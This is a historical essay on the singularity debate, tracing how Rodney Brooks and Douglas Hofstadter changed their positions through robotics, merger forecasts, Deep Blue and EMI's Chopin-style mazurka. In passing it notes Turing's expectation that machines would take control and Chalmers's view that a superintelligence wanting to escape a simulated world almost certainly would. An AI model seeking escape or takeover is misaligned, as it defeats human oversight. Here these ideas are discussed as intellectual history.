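# Rodney Brooks, Douglas Hofstadter and the singularity: how two AI scientists changed their positions

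## What the singularity debate was about and who the two scientists are

The singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and changes life in unpredictable ways. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and roboticists developed the idea between the 1960s and the 2000s, while most academic researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ignored it. Rodney Brooks and Douglas Hofstadter engaged with it, and both later changed their positions. Around 2000, Brooks, a roboticist, forecast that people would merge with their machines. He later became a leading public critic of singularity forecasts and of doom forecasts, which predict that advanced AI will or may well destroy or permanently displace humanity. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, doubted the singularity for decades. By his interview with the science writer John Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on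 Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, he thought it "very possible" and was "very frightened".

### Four statements of the idea

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Later writers would call this a superintelligence, meaning a machine intelligence far above the human level in nearly every field. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this cycle an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. His abstract begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent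 machine." But he attached a condition, which people who quote him sometimes leave out, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, named the idea and predicted when it would happen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. After that point, he argued, "our models must be discarded", because the minds driving events would be as far above ours as ours are above those of animals. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity", though Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress rather than superhuman intellect.

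Hans Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, described a future humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny" in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) added a timetable: robots with roughly the brain power of a reptile by 2010, robots that could learn by 2020, simulate their surroundings by 2030 and reason by 2040. After 2050 their successors could replace people "in every essential task". To reach these dates, he estimated that matching the human retina would take about a billion computations a second, scaled that up to ten trillion for a whole brain, and estimated when hardware would reach that speed.

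The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied entirely on extrapolation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so the growth rate was also rising. From this and similar trends he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, gives his predicted dates as 2029 for an AI that can do whatever a human can and 2045 for the singularity.

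An obvious objection to Kurzweil's method is that growth in computing speed is not the same as growth in intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers raised this objection when he brought the subject into academic philosophy, though he took the singularity seriously. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued that the history of AI suggests the main obstacle is software, because faster machines do not help until somebody finds the right algorithms.

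### Explosion, replacement and merger

People have been lumping these writers together ever since. Yudkowsky (2007), one of the first people to work full time on the dangers of advanced AI, complained about this "Singularity paste" and separated the three views. Kurzweil believed that technology would accelerate along smooth curves, Vinge that there is a point past which nobody can predict the future, and Good that there would be a feedback loop. In their strong forms these views contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099 is assuming that smarter-than-human minds will neither break the trend nor make prediction hopeless.

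Yudkowsky sorted theories of how change happens. What Brooks and Hofstadter believed is easier to follow if we sort instead by what is supposed to happen to people, and distinguish between an intelligence explosion, replacement by machine successors, and merger with machines.

Chalmers breaks the intelligence explosion into three steps: first a machine as intelligent as an average human, then one more intelligent than any human, then one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last step. Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines only get faster. Suppose machines that design processors need two years of their own thinking time to double processor speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then run on the faster hardware, so the next doubling takes one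 year and the one after that takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit. An explosion could lead to any of the four outcomes he lists for humans: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, or integration with them.

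Replacement is the claim that machines will take over from humans in carrying on civilisation. Moravec's timetable to 2050 depends on steadily better hardware and several decades of robotics work, not on an intelligence explosion. Replacement also need not involve killing anyone. In his picture, industry moves into the solar system and leaves the Earth as a subsidised nature preserve where "meek humans" live on, while the machines, "the children of our minds", spread through the universe. For people who would find the preserve dull, he described a robot surgeon that copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, discarding the tissue after copying it.

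The merger forecast is the prediction that people will take technology into their bodies until the line between humans and robots disappears. Merger is central for Kurzweil, who calls the singularity the culmination of a "merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology" in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. But merger could also happen slowly, implant by implant, without any machine ever surpassing us. Vinge listed close links between people and computers as one of four routes to the singularity and had hoped it would be the safe one. He ended up unsure, because he thought a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than an enhanced human shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

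The idea that humans will merge with machines also links the forecasts to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to move beyond present human biology. Kurzweil's promise that the singularity will let people "transcend these limitations of our biological bodies and brains" is close to a statement of the movement's aims. But a roboticist can predict that people will fill their bodies with electronics without joining a movement that wants them to, a distinction that matters in Brooks's case.

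### Brooks and Hofstadter

Both men are establishment scientists. Unlike independent futurists, they have held recognised academic posts and had standing in AI or cognitive science, though their standing is of different kinds.

Brooks has held about as much institutional authority as anyone in AI. He studied mathematics at Flinders University in South Australia, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. From 1997 to 2007, he directed the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then the larger laboratory that absorbed it, according to his MIT CSAIL biography page, *Rodney Brooks*. He also co-founded the robotics company iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, in 1990, then Rethink Robotics, and then Robust AI, where he is chief technology officer. The National Academy of Sciences elected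 him in 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he started in AI in January 1976 and prefers to call himself "a realist".

Brooks dissented on scientific grounds from the approach that prevailed when he arrived at MIT, in which programs reasoned over symbols that stood for the world. He held that intelligence depends on a body acting in the physical world, a view now called embodied intelligence, and he built robots, some modelled on walking insects, that reacted directly to their sensors. Lately he has turned to the history of an assumption many of his colleagues share, that thinking is a kind of computation in both brains and machines.

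Hofstadter owes his authority mainly to his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a long, playful study of how a self could arise from mindless parts. It won a Pulitzer Prize and drew many of its readers into AI. Hofstadter was born in New York in 1945, the son of the physicist Robert Hofstadter. According to the Bibliotheca Alexandrina, he earned a degree in mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at the University of Oregon in 1975. He became a distinguished professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2009.

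At Indiana, Hofstadter directed the Fluid Analogies Research Group. According to *Douglas Hofstadter*, a profile by the radio programme To the Best of Our Knowledge, the group spent some 25 years writing programs that model human concepts, on the premise that creative analogy-making would follow once those concepts became fluid enough. That put him at odds with most AI researchers, who wanted programs that performed well and cared much less whether they worked as people do. He was also never quite a full-time AI researcher. He told Horgan that he sees himself more and more as an artist, and that cognitive science is "only a small part" of what he does. So he talks about AI as a student of the human mind, and he has not built systems of the kind that now frighten him. He did, however, take the singularity seriously when few professors would, and organised symposia on superintelligent machines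 at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

### Five questions

A person can change their mind about AI on any of five questions, and the forecasters disagreed with each other on nearly all of them.

1. Is human-level AI possible in principle? The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer can reproduce human thought, and the philosopher John Searle that a program could imitate a mind without having one. Chalmers replies that the singularity argument needs only behaviour. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.
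2. How soon? Good's deadline passed in 2000. Yudkowsky once named 2021 and later disowned the estimate. Vinge's window has four years left to run. Chalmers, in 2010, gave human-level AI better than even odds by 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.
3. By what route? Good expected vast artificial neural circuits. Moravec bet on robots that must see and move, Kurzweil on reverse-engineering the brain. Vinge thought that computer networks might "wake up", or that biologists might improve the human intellect directly.
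4. Would it be good or bad? Moravec and Vinge foresaw rather similar futures and felt quite differently about them. What Moravec welcomed as a natural succession Vinge expected to be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities.
5. What should be done? Vinge thought prohibition useless, because any government that held back would merely ensure that someone else got there first. The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, and Kurzweil opposed him. Chalmers suggested raising early AIs inside simulated worlds, while conceding that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

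An invented case shows why the second and fourth questions need separate answers. In 2005 a chemist called Marta believes that human-level AI will be a catastrophe but is three hundred years away, so she never brings it up. In 2025 she still believes that it will be a catastrophe, but she now expects it in ten years and can hardly talk about anything else. She has changed only the date, though her friends say that she has turned against AI. If she had always expected it in 2035 and had gone from delight to dread, her friends would have noticed much the same change in her, but the explanation would be completely different.

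Historians of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, care about such cases because they bear on where the field's ideas came from. Rival accounts trace those ideas through mainstream science or through futurist subcultures, and the early texts give some support to each. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the concern to Good, Vinge and Kurzweil in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) goes back to 1951, when Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that we should expect machines eventually to take control. Turing and Good were eminent scientists, but Chalmers observes that after Good the discussion moved largely to internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. Brooks and Hofstadter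 held university posts throughout those years, knew the futurists' arguments, and put their opinions on record both before and after they changed. We can therefore ask whether they changed their minds because of the futurists' arguments or because of something they saw machines do or fail to do.

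## Brooks forecasts that people will merge with machines, 1985–2002

Brooks became known in the 1980s for simple robots that could cross a cluttered room without a map or a plan. That work led him to argue, by 2002, that a human being is much the same sort of machine as one of his walking robots, but with many more parts, and that people would soon start modifying themselves as they modify machines.

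### A robot built in layers

Most robot builders at the time divided a control program by function. One module turned sensor readings into a description of the room, another planned a route, and another drove the motors. The robot could do nothing until all of them worked. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), an MIT memo, Brooks divided the program by behaviour instead. His list of eight behaviours started with avoiding objects, wandering, exploring and building maps, and ended with reasoning about how objects behave. Each behaviour got its own layer connecting sensors to motors, so the robot could act as soon as the bottom layer worked. He called this the subsumption architecture, because each new layer subsumes the ones beneath it.

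His first robot of this kind, Allen, had twelve sonar sensors and a cable to a computer that ran the program. Brooks described three of its layers in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990).

The bottom layer avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object that returned it, with a strength proportional to 1/*d*² for an object *d* metres away, and added the pushes as vectors. Suppose a wall is one metre ahead of Allen and a chair is two metres to Allen's left. The wall pushes backwards with a strength of 1 and the chair pushes to the right with a strength of ¼, so Allen backs away, veering slightly right. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something appeared directly in front of it as it moved forward. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried off.

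The next layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random heading, added this to the pushes from nearby obstacles, and sent the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command, so Allen still steered around the furniture. The halt reflex also still worked.

The top layer made Allen explore by using the sonar to find a distant place and replacing the random heading with one that led there. Allen still went off course to avoid obstacles, so this layer also had to track how far the robot had travelled and send down corrections.

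A higher layer replaces a lower layer's messages by what Brooks called suppression. The layers consist of small, simple machines that send messages to one another along wires, and a higher layer can tap into a wire in a lower one. When a message arrives on the tap, it blocks the wire's normal traffic for two ticks of the clock (about 0.04 seconds each in most of the robots) and travels on as if it had come from the original source. A higher layer therefore has to keep sending messages to keep control. If it breaks down or stops sending messages, the layer below regains control in about a tenth of a second.

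Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry needed very little computing power. Each ran a three-layer program on a single chip with 256 logic gates. They chased moving objects and stopped short of hitting them, although no part of the program specified following at a safe distance. One layer drove the car towards whatever moved, and another stopped it from colliding.

### Sensing before reasoning

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* and a companion paper, "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks turned this engineering into a theory of intelligence. He criticized classical AI, which reasons over symbols. In one standard exercise, a program works out how a monkey can reach some bananas, starting from a description that lists boxes, bananas and what is above what. Brooks objected that the right description depends on the task. A monkey that wants to know whether the bananas are rotten needs a different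 one, and somebody has to produce it before the reasoning can begin. His robots mostly did without such descriptions. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, and a robot only has to sense it often enough and in the right way.

He also argued from evolution. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Because moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve, Brooks concluded that they are the hard part and that language and reasoning are "all rather simple" once they are in place. He recognized that the dates could also mean that symbols were the breakthrough that sped everything up, in which case AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse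 than his own.

That was good evidence about the robots of the 1980s, but weaker evidence about intelligence in general. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, because a program working inside an operating system or a database also faces a real environment, where experiments cost much less. The layered design also had problems. Herbert, a far more ambitious layered robot with 24 processors and an arm for collecting drinks cans, was unreliable, and there is no record of it completing the whole job without a fault. Other roboticists found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, which made each new layer harder to design.

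### The argument for merger

By the late 1990s Brooks was building humanoid robots, and reporters kept asking him whether clever robots would decide that people were useless and take over. He answered them in 2000, when the website Edge asked its contributors for the most important unreported story of the day. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) wrote that "pure robots" would never take over from people because there would be no people left, in the present sense of the word.

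Brooks's argument starts from the premise that human bodies are machines. He stated it most directly in "The Merger of Flesh and Machines", his essay in the 2002 collection *The Next Fifty Years*. He wrote that people are therefore open to "the same technological manipulations we routinely apply to machines".

Brooks then pointed out that surgeons had already begun merging people with machines. Thousands of deaf people could hear again through cochlear implants, which connect electronics directly to nerves. Retinal chips, then in trials, gave some blind people simple perceptions. While waiting for a lift at MIT, Brooks saw a colleague who had lost both legs step out on prototype robotic legs with exposed computers, batteries and wiring. Elsewhere, researchers were putting chips into animals, and sometimes people, and letting neurons grow onto the chips.

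The third premise is that people will accept all this. Brooks expected a few decades of moral argument, with some cultures resisting longer than others. He noted that organ transplants were routine in the United States but unacceptable in Japan. But he thought competition would overcome this resistance. Schools might soon have to stop children from switching on their neural internet implants during the SAT, the American college entrance test. Not long afterwards, a child might need an implant to have any chance in a new version of the test. From these premises he concluded that people would become "a merger between flesh and machines" and would stay a step ahead of pure robots.

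In MIT Technology Review's *Toward a Brain-Internet Link* (2003), Brooks describes trying to remember who sang "La Bamba" and wishing he had a wireless internet connection in his head. He thought ordinary people might be comfortable with such an implant by 2020. He also expected visual implants to help the blind by 2010 as much as cochlear implants helped the deaf. Neither device arrived by the date he gave, although in *The Robot Invasion Is Coming* (2010) he still expected flesh and machines to be integrated.

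The premise about acceptance is the weakest. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's other large computing laboratory, had already attacked the idea of using brain implants to move information in and out of the head. In *Brain Implants*, Dertouzos (1999) granted that people have plastic surgery for silly reasons but thought that any sensible person would hesitate before tampering with the body's "physical core". Brooks usually compared implants to laser eye surgery at the shopping mall, but that surgery does not require opening the skull. Cochlear implants do not show that healthy people would accept brain implants either, because they restore a lost sense, while a healthy person would gain only convenience. The school test is a better argument because it explains why healthy people might feel forced to get implants too. But that pressure begins only once enough people have implants that give them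 an advantage.

### Are people machines?

In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) defended the first premise at length. He used "machine" to mean a collection of parts that interact according to rules, with nothing in it beyond what mathematics, physics and chemistry can describe. He argued that the body is a machine because it consists of molecules that behave in this way. He compared people to Genghis, his walking robot, and said that we are "somewhat more complex in quantity but not in quality".

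Brooks next argues that machines could have feelings. He reasons that people are machines and have emotions, so being a machine does not rule emotions out. If engineers made an exact copy of a person from the same materials, it would have emotions too. They could then change the copy gradually until it was made of silicon and steel but still worked the same way. Anyone who denies that this final version has feelings must say which change ended them, and why.

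Brooks thought that people resist this conclusion because they want to be special. In his view, Copernicus took away our place at the centre of the universe and Darwin took away our separate creation, which left emotions as the "last bastion" of our specialness. He accepted that his own robots had only imitation emotions, but he had seen how easily people respond to an imitation. When a robot doll that his company was developing began to cry for its bottle, Jim Lynch, the hard-nosed engineer who had designed its electronics, hurried to find one instead of switching the doll off. Brooks admitted to a similar double standard, since he believed that his children were machines but loved them unconditionally.

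Stephen Talbott, who wrote the technology newsletter NetFuture, was not persuaded. He subtitled his essay, also called *Flesh and Machines*, "The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks". In a later book version, published by O'Reilly, he lists six statements that we or our bodies are machines, all from pages 173 to 175 of Brooks's book, and complains of "tedious repetition". Talbott has a point, since Brooks himself conceded that these disputes rest on "core sets of unshakable beliefs", including his own.

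On Brooks's definition, though, the claim amounts to ordinary materialism, which most biologists accept and which hardly needs three pages of argument. The further conclusions he drew from the word "machine" do not follow from that definition. A body can obey the laws of physics and chemistry without resembling Genghis in any useful way or being something engineers can take apart and upgrade. The merger forecast requires the body to be upgradable as well as rule-governed, and only experience with implants can show whether it is upgradable.

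Reviewers of the book were often more struck by its household robots than by its forecast that people will merge with machines. Beliefnet's *Robots R Us* (2002) described the book as fascinating but counted robots that dust and do the laundry among its "many wild notions". iRobot began selling the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, later that year.

### The missing ingredient

Brooks had argued that people are machines, so he had to explain why the machines he and others built were so much less lifelike than people or even insects. Visitors to his laboratory enjoyed meeting Kismet, a robot head with facial expressions, but got bored with it after a while.

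Researchers in artificial life, who simulate living things on computers, had run into the same problem. In 1991 the biologist Tom Ray presented a program called Tierra, in which short pieces of code copied themselves, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer. Parasites soon evolved that were less than half the length of the original program and relied on longer programs to copy them. Tierra caused great excitement, but years of further work, some of it on thousands of linked computers, produced little that was more interesting. A few years later Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks that could swim, crawl and fight over a green cube, but progress stalled there as well.

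Brooks considered four explanations. The models might have a few settings wrong, their environments might be too simple, or the computers might be too slow. He thought none of these was likely to be enough by itself, and favored a fourth, that biologists and engineers were overlooking something about living systems, which he called "the juice". He had raised the possibility in a 2001 *Nature* essay, "The Relationship Between Matter and Life", and in the book he explained it by analogy. If programmers simulated falling and colliding objects but left out mass, the falling would look perfect, because all objects accelerate alike in Earth's gravity, but the collisions would never come out right, however much the programmers adjusted the settings or sped up the computer.

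He expected the juice to be a new piece of mathematics, comparable to the idea of computation, which a nineteenth-century mathematician could have learned in a few days. Penrose instead looked to quantum effects inside cells, and Chalmers suggested a new fundamental property of nature. Brooks mentioned two possible places to look. Real matter cannot appear from nowhere, as it can in a simulation, and molecules constantly settle into shapes that would take an enormous amount of computation to work out.

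Two years earlier, in *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?*, Brooks (2000) had said that people who appeal to scientific principles we do not yet understand might as well call them an "elixir of life". He also thought that sufficiently large computers could model all the interactions of our molecules. By 2002 he was appealing to an undiscovered principle himself, though he insisted that it was not an elixir. He took no position on whether people are more than conventional computers. He admitted that he had no data, which was also his complaint against Penrose and Chalmers.

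Some later developments count against Brooks's view. He had said that general object recognition might have to wait for the missing principle he called "the juice", and that it was probably a vain hope that neural networks simply needed five layers instead of three. Within about ten years, networks with more layers, more data and faster chips had transformed object recognition. Artificial life, where the case for a missing principle was always stronger, had no comparable breakthrough.

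### Brooks against Moravec and Kurzweil

Brooks knew the futurists' ideas first-hand. He met Moravec when Moravec was living in his Stanford laboratory and thinking about tree-like robots. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* draws on Moravec's argument that intelligence depends on mobility and vision, but Brooks disagreed with him about copying minds into computers.

He made fun of it with a story from a 1993 conference in Austria, which Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints from the book. His former colleague Pattie Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to download their consciousness, and compared the dates with the predictors' ages. Every predictor expected the technology at about the time they turned seventy. The story is a fair warning about wishful thinking, but it does not fit Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, his date for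 the singularity.

Brooks gave a more serious reason for doubt in Salon's interview *Flesh, robots and God*. He said that an individual's consciousness may be so bound up with that person's brain and development that nobody will manage to download it for three or four hundred years. This doubt fits his view that intelligence depends on a body. It also helps to explain why he forecast implants, which let a person keep the original brain. Brooks did not belong to the movement either. In *Flesh and Machines* he listed extropianism, an early form of transhumanism, and "technofuturism" among the beliefs that atheists hold as dogmatically as other people hold religions.

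Kurzweil (2002) answered in *Review of Flesh and Machines*, in the February 2002 issue of *Wired*. He was friendly, calling Brooks a "consummate teacher" and endorsing his replies to Penrose and Searle. They agreed that computers would match the brain's raw computing power within a couple of decades. Kurzweil based a timetable for the singularity on that forecast, but Brooks objected that Kurzweil had not explained where the software would come from, and that he had left out the body's role in thought and the hormones and neurotransmitters that bathe the brain.

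Kurzweil replied that the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain. He said that hormones and neurotransmitters carry relatively little information and are easier to model than neurons. He added that a roboticist in particular should know that engineers can build bodies, and that virtual bodies would also work. He expected the "juice" to be a set of biological principles, some already known, and thought that studying the brain would reveal the rest.

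His answer about hormones deals with how much computation it would take to simulate them, but Brooks was more worried that nobody knew what needed simulating. In the book's thought experiment, scientists from a society that has electricity but has never invented computers receive a working one. They can measure the signals on every wire, but Brooks suspected that they would have to invent the idea of computation before they could make sense of the measurements. He also allowed that the measurements might lead them to invent it, after which progress would be rapid, which is roughly what Kurzweil was predicting for neuroscience.

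### Would merger prevent a takeover?

Brooks's reassurance is that no unmodified humans will remain to be displaced and that modified humans will outperform pure robots.

In a passage from page 236 of the book, which Stanford University's *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control* quotes, Brooks wrote that "We will be taking over from ourselves", meaning people who could redesign their own genomes and body plans. This is less comforting than it seems, because someone who feared that humanity as we know it would disappear might reply that this is what they were afraid of. Charles Rubin raised a similar objection to Moravec and Kurzweil in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), asking whom their "we" refers to once people have abandoned their bodies. The objection is weaker against the early stages of the process Brooks describes, since a woman with a cochlear implant is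 plainly the same woman, but it applies to the redesigned people on page 236 almost as strongly as it does to Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts. In Brooks's own example, people who refuse implants are also displaced by classmates who accept them.

The second claim looks almost true by definition. If engineers can implant in people whatever they can build into a robot, then a merged person has everything the robot has plus a human brain. The missing juice strengthens the claim, because robots must do without it as long as nobody knows what it is, and a person with implants already has it.

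But the claim assumes that implants keep pace with robot hardware. Suppose robot hardware doubles in speed every two years and surgeons need eight years of trials before they can put a new chip into a healthy person. The implanted chip is then always four doublings behind, or sixteen times slower than the newest robot's chip. A human brain might make up for that constant gap, but in a speed explosion like the one Chalmers described, the gap grows without limit while the person waits for surgery. Even a chip implanted without delay would have to work with neurons that run at their old speed.

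So merger protects people only if there is no intelligence explosion, and Brooks had separate reasons for ruling one out. He told Salon that engineers would build robots gradually over twenty to forty years, keep the features they liked and put controls on any that became "uppity". He thought a lone genius was no more likely to build a dangerous robot in secret than to build a 747 in the backyard. If he was right, people would have decades to notice and correct their mistakes, whether or not anyone had a brain implant.

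## Hofstadter rejects the singularity and fears it, 1979–2008

Like Brooks, Hofstadter believes that people are machines, and he built a theory of the mind on that belief in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, more than twenty years before *Flesh and Machines*. Brooks expected people to stay ahead of their robots by putting the same technology into their own bodies, while Hofstadter thought machines were nowhere near human intelligence and hoped they would stay that way. In the 1990s a chess program and a music program did things he had predicted no such program would do, and the music program frightened him.

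### The mind as a pattern

Hofstadter treats a mind as a pattern of activity and thinks it does not matter what the pattern is made of. In "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye", a 2002 essay, he wrote that he could imagine thought in silicon as easily as in carbon, with emotions and first-person awareness. He therefore disagreed with Searle. In Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder's *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"* (2008), he said there is no sharp line between a simulation of a complex thing and the thing itself, only "lots and lots of shades of gray".

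The self is part of the pattern. To survive, an animal has to represent its surroundings in its brain, and because the brain is part of those surroundings, it ends up representing itself. Hofstadter calls this a strange loop and thinks that an "I" consists of nothing more. On this view, selves come in degrees. Animals have less of a self than people do, and a dead person survives to a small extent in the brains of close friends and family, because a coarse copy of the pattern is still active there.

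Hofstadter also had a view on how complicated the pattern has to be. He expected genuine AI to arrive only when some new kind of hardware had the same general architecture as a brain and the same degree of complexity. This view seems to have rested on faith, and in the 2002 essay he said that he had "always run on faith" on this point.

He put analogy at the centre of that architecture, and by analogy he means something much broader than the word puzzles in IQ tests. You make an analogy when a friend describes missing a flight and you say the same thing happened to you, although you missed a ferry. Journalists make one with Watergate when they add "-gate" to the name of a new scandal. Hofstadter's research group studied this ability using strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, how should ijk change? Nearly everyone says ijl. But xyz is harder, because z has no successor. You could go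 back to the start of the alphabet and answer xya. Or you could notice that xyz sits at the end of the alphabet much as abc sits at the beginning, and change the first letter to the one before it, which gives wyz. To solve the puzzle well, you have to decide for yourself which features matter. Hofstadter told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that he got "a huge kick" out of the inflexibility of the programs he and his doctoral students designed, because it reminded him how subtle the human mind is.

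### Chess and music in 1979

Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter listed ten questions about the future of AI and gave his guesses. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no, because he thought a program that could beat everyone would be a generally intelligent one that also played chess. Such a program might turn down a game and say it would rather talk about poetry.

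He had been talking to Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and chess champion who had studied how experts play. Experiments showed that strong players recognise kinds of position that call for particular kinds of plan, rather than working through huge numbers of possible continuations. For Hofstadter, recognising kinds of situation is analogy-making, an ability people use in every other part of life. He reasoned that if championship chess requires this ability, a champion program must be able to do far more than play chess. The programs of the mid-1970s gave him no reason to doubt this. They relied on brute-force search and played like good amateurs, although the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a program would be world champion within ten years.

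He was more emphatic about music. He thought programs would not produce new kinds of beauty for a long time. He had heard people suggest that a twenty-dollar "music box" might soon produce the pieces Chopin or Bach would have written had they lived longer, and he called this "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". Hofstadter hears music as a message from one soul to another, so he thought a program would need to have lived and felt something before it could write like Chopin. He later told the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, that he would "have staked [his] life on it".

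In both cases Hofstadter looked at how people do something and concluded that a machine would have to do it the same way. His theory of the mind does not require this conclusion. Someone could agree that minds are immensely complex patterns and still expect a simple program to match them at a particular task by another method.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It did this mainly by searching through possible sequences of moves, scoring the position at the end of each one, and choosing the move that led to the best score it could force. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each player means checking 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. Deep Blue could examine roughly 200 million positions a second, so it could have checked them all in about nine seconds, even without the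 shortcuts that let chess programs skip most of them.

The program otherwise contained very little knowledge of chess. It could not explain what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. It was a champion that could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter had said that no such program would exist, and he later admitted that he had been "dead wrong".

But Hofstadter did not give up the theory. In the 2002 essay he compared chess with arithmetic. Computers had long ago overtaken people at calculating the digits of π, he argued, and nobody had felt humiliated. People had learned that calculation is more mechanical than they had realised, and now they had learned the same about chess. In a magazine profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He had learned nothing from its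 victory about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

Hofstadter was right about Kasparov. The match did not refute his account of human chess, because a program that wins by searching is no evidence about whether people win by perceiving. But it did refute his reason for thinking that such programs were far off, because he had assumed that only perception could produce play that good. His reply also carries a risk: if we call every task mechanical as soon as a simple program masters it, no program can count as evidence against the theory. Hofstadter avoided this problem because he had taken a position on music in advance and was not prepared to call Chopin mechanical.

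### EMI's mazurka

Hofstadter had begun worrying about music composed by computers two years before Kasparov's defeat. *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* describes how he came across a book in the spring of 1995 by David Cope, who taught music at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It contained a mazurka in the style of Chopin by Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. Hofstadter had played the fifty or sixty real Chopin mazurkas dozens of times and was sure that nobody could fool him. He played the piece several times on his piano and was "truly shaken". It sounded slightly nostalgic and a little Polish, and it did not seem to be copied. He telephoned Cope.

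Cope had been working on EMI since 1981. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter summarizes the method as chopping up a composer's pieces and reassembling them under two constraints. Where fragments join, each voice has to move from note to note much as it does in the originals. Fragments also have to keep positions in the overall plan similar to those they came from. For example, EMI would tend to use a phrase from the end of a section in a Chopin mazurka near the end of a section in the new piece, and only after a phrase that leads into it smoothly. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece has to fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture. He says that if he had only read about this design and never heard the music, he would have paid it little or no attention.

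Hofstadter began lecturing on EMI around the United States and Canada, and tested his audiences. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, the audience heard two mazurkas, a little-known one by Chopin and one by EMI, and voted on which was which. According to him, nearly all the composition and music-theory faculty mistook the EMI piece for the Chopin. Kala Pierson, a student who had voted the same way, wrote to him afterwards about the "collective gasp" when he announced the answer.

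This was good theatre but a limited experiment. Everyone in the hall judged the same two pieces, so even a hundred votes would amount to one comparison. Hofstadter chose which EMI mazurka to bring, and another might have fooled nobody. Using an obscure Chopin mazurka stopped people from recognising it, but an obscure piece may also be less typical. A human pianist played the EMI piece and could have added some of the expression that listeners credited to the composer. Hofstadter also gives no count of the votes.

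Still, nearly all the professors were wrong, so they must have heard a difference. If they had been guessing, about half would have been right. EMI's piece must have fitted their idea of Chopin better than Chopin's own did. EMI finds and reuses patterns that recur across a composer's work, so its output may well be more typical of Chopin than some of what he wrote.

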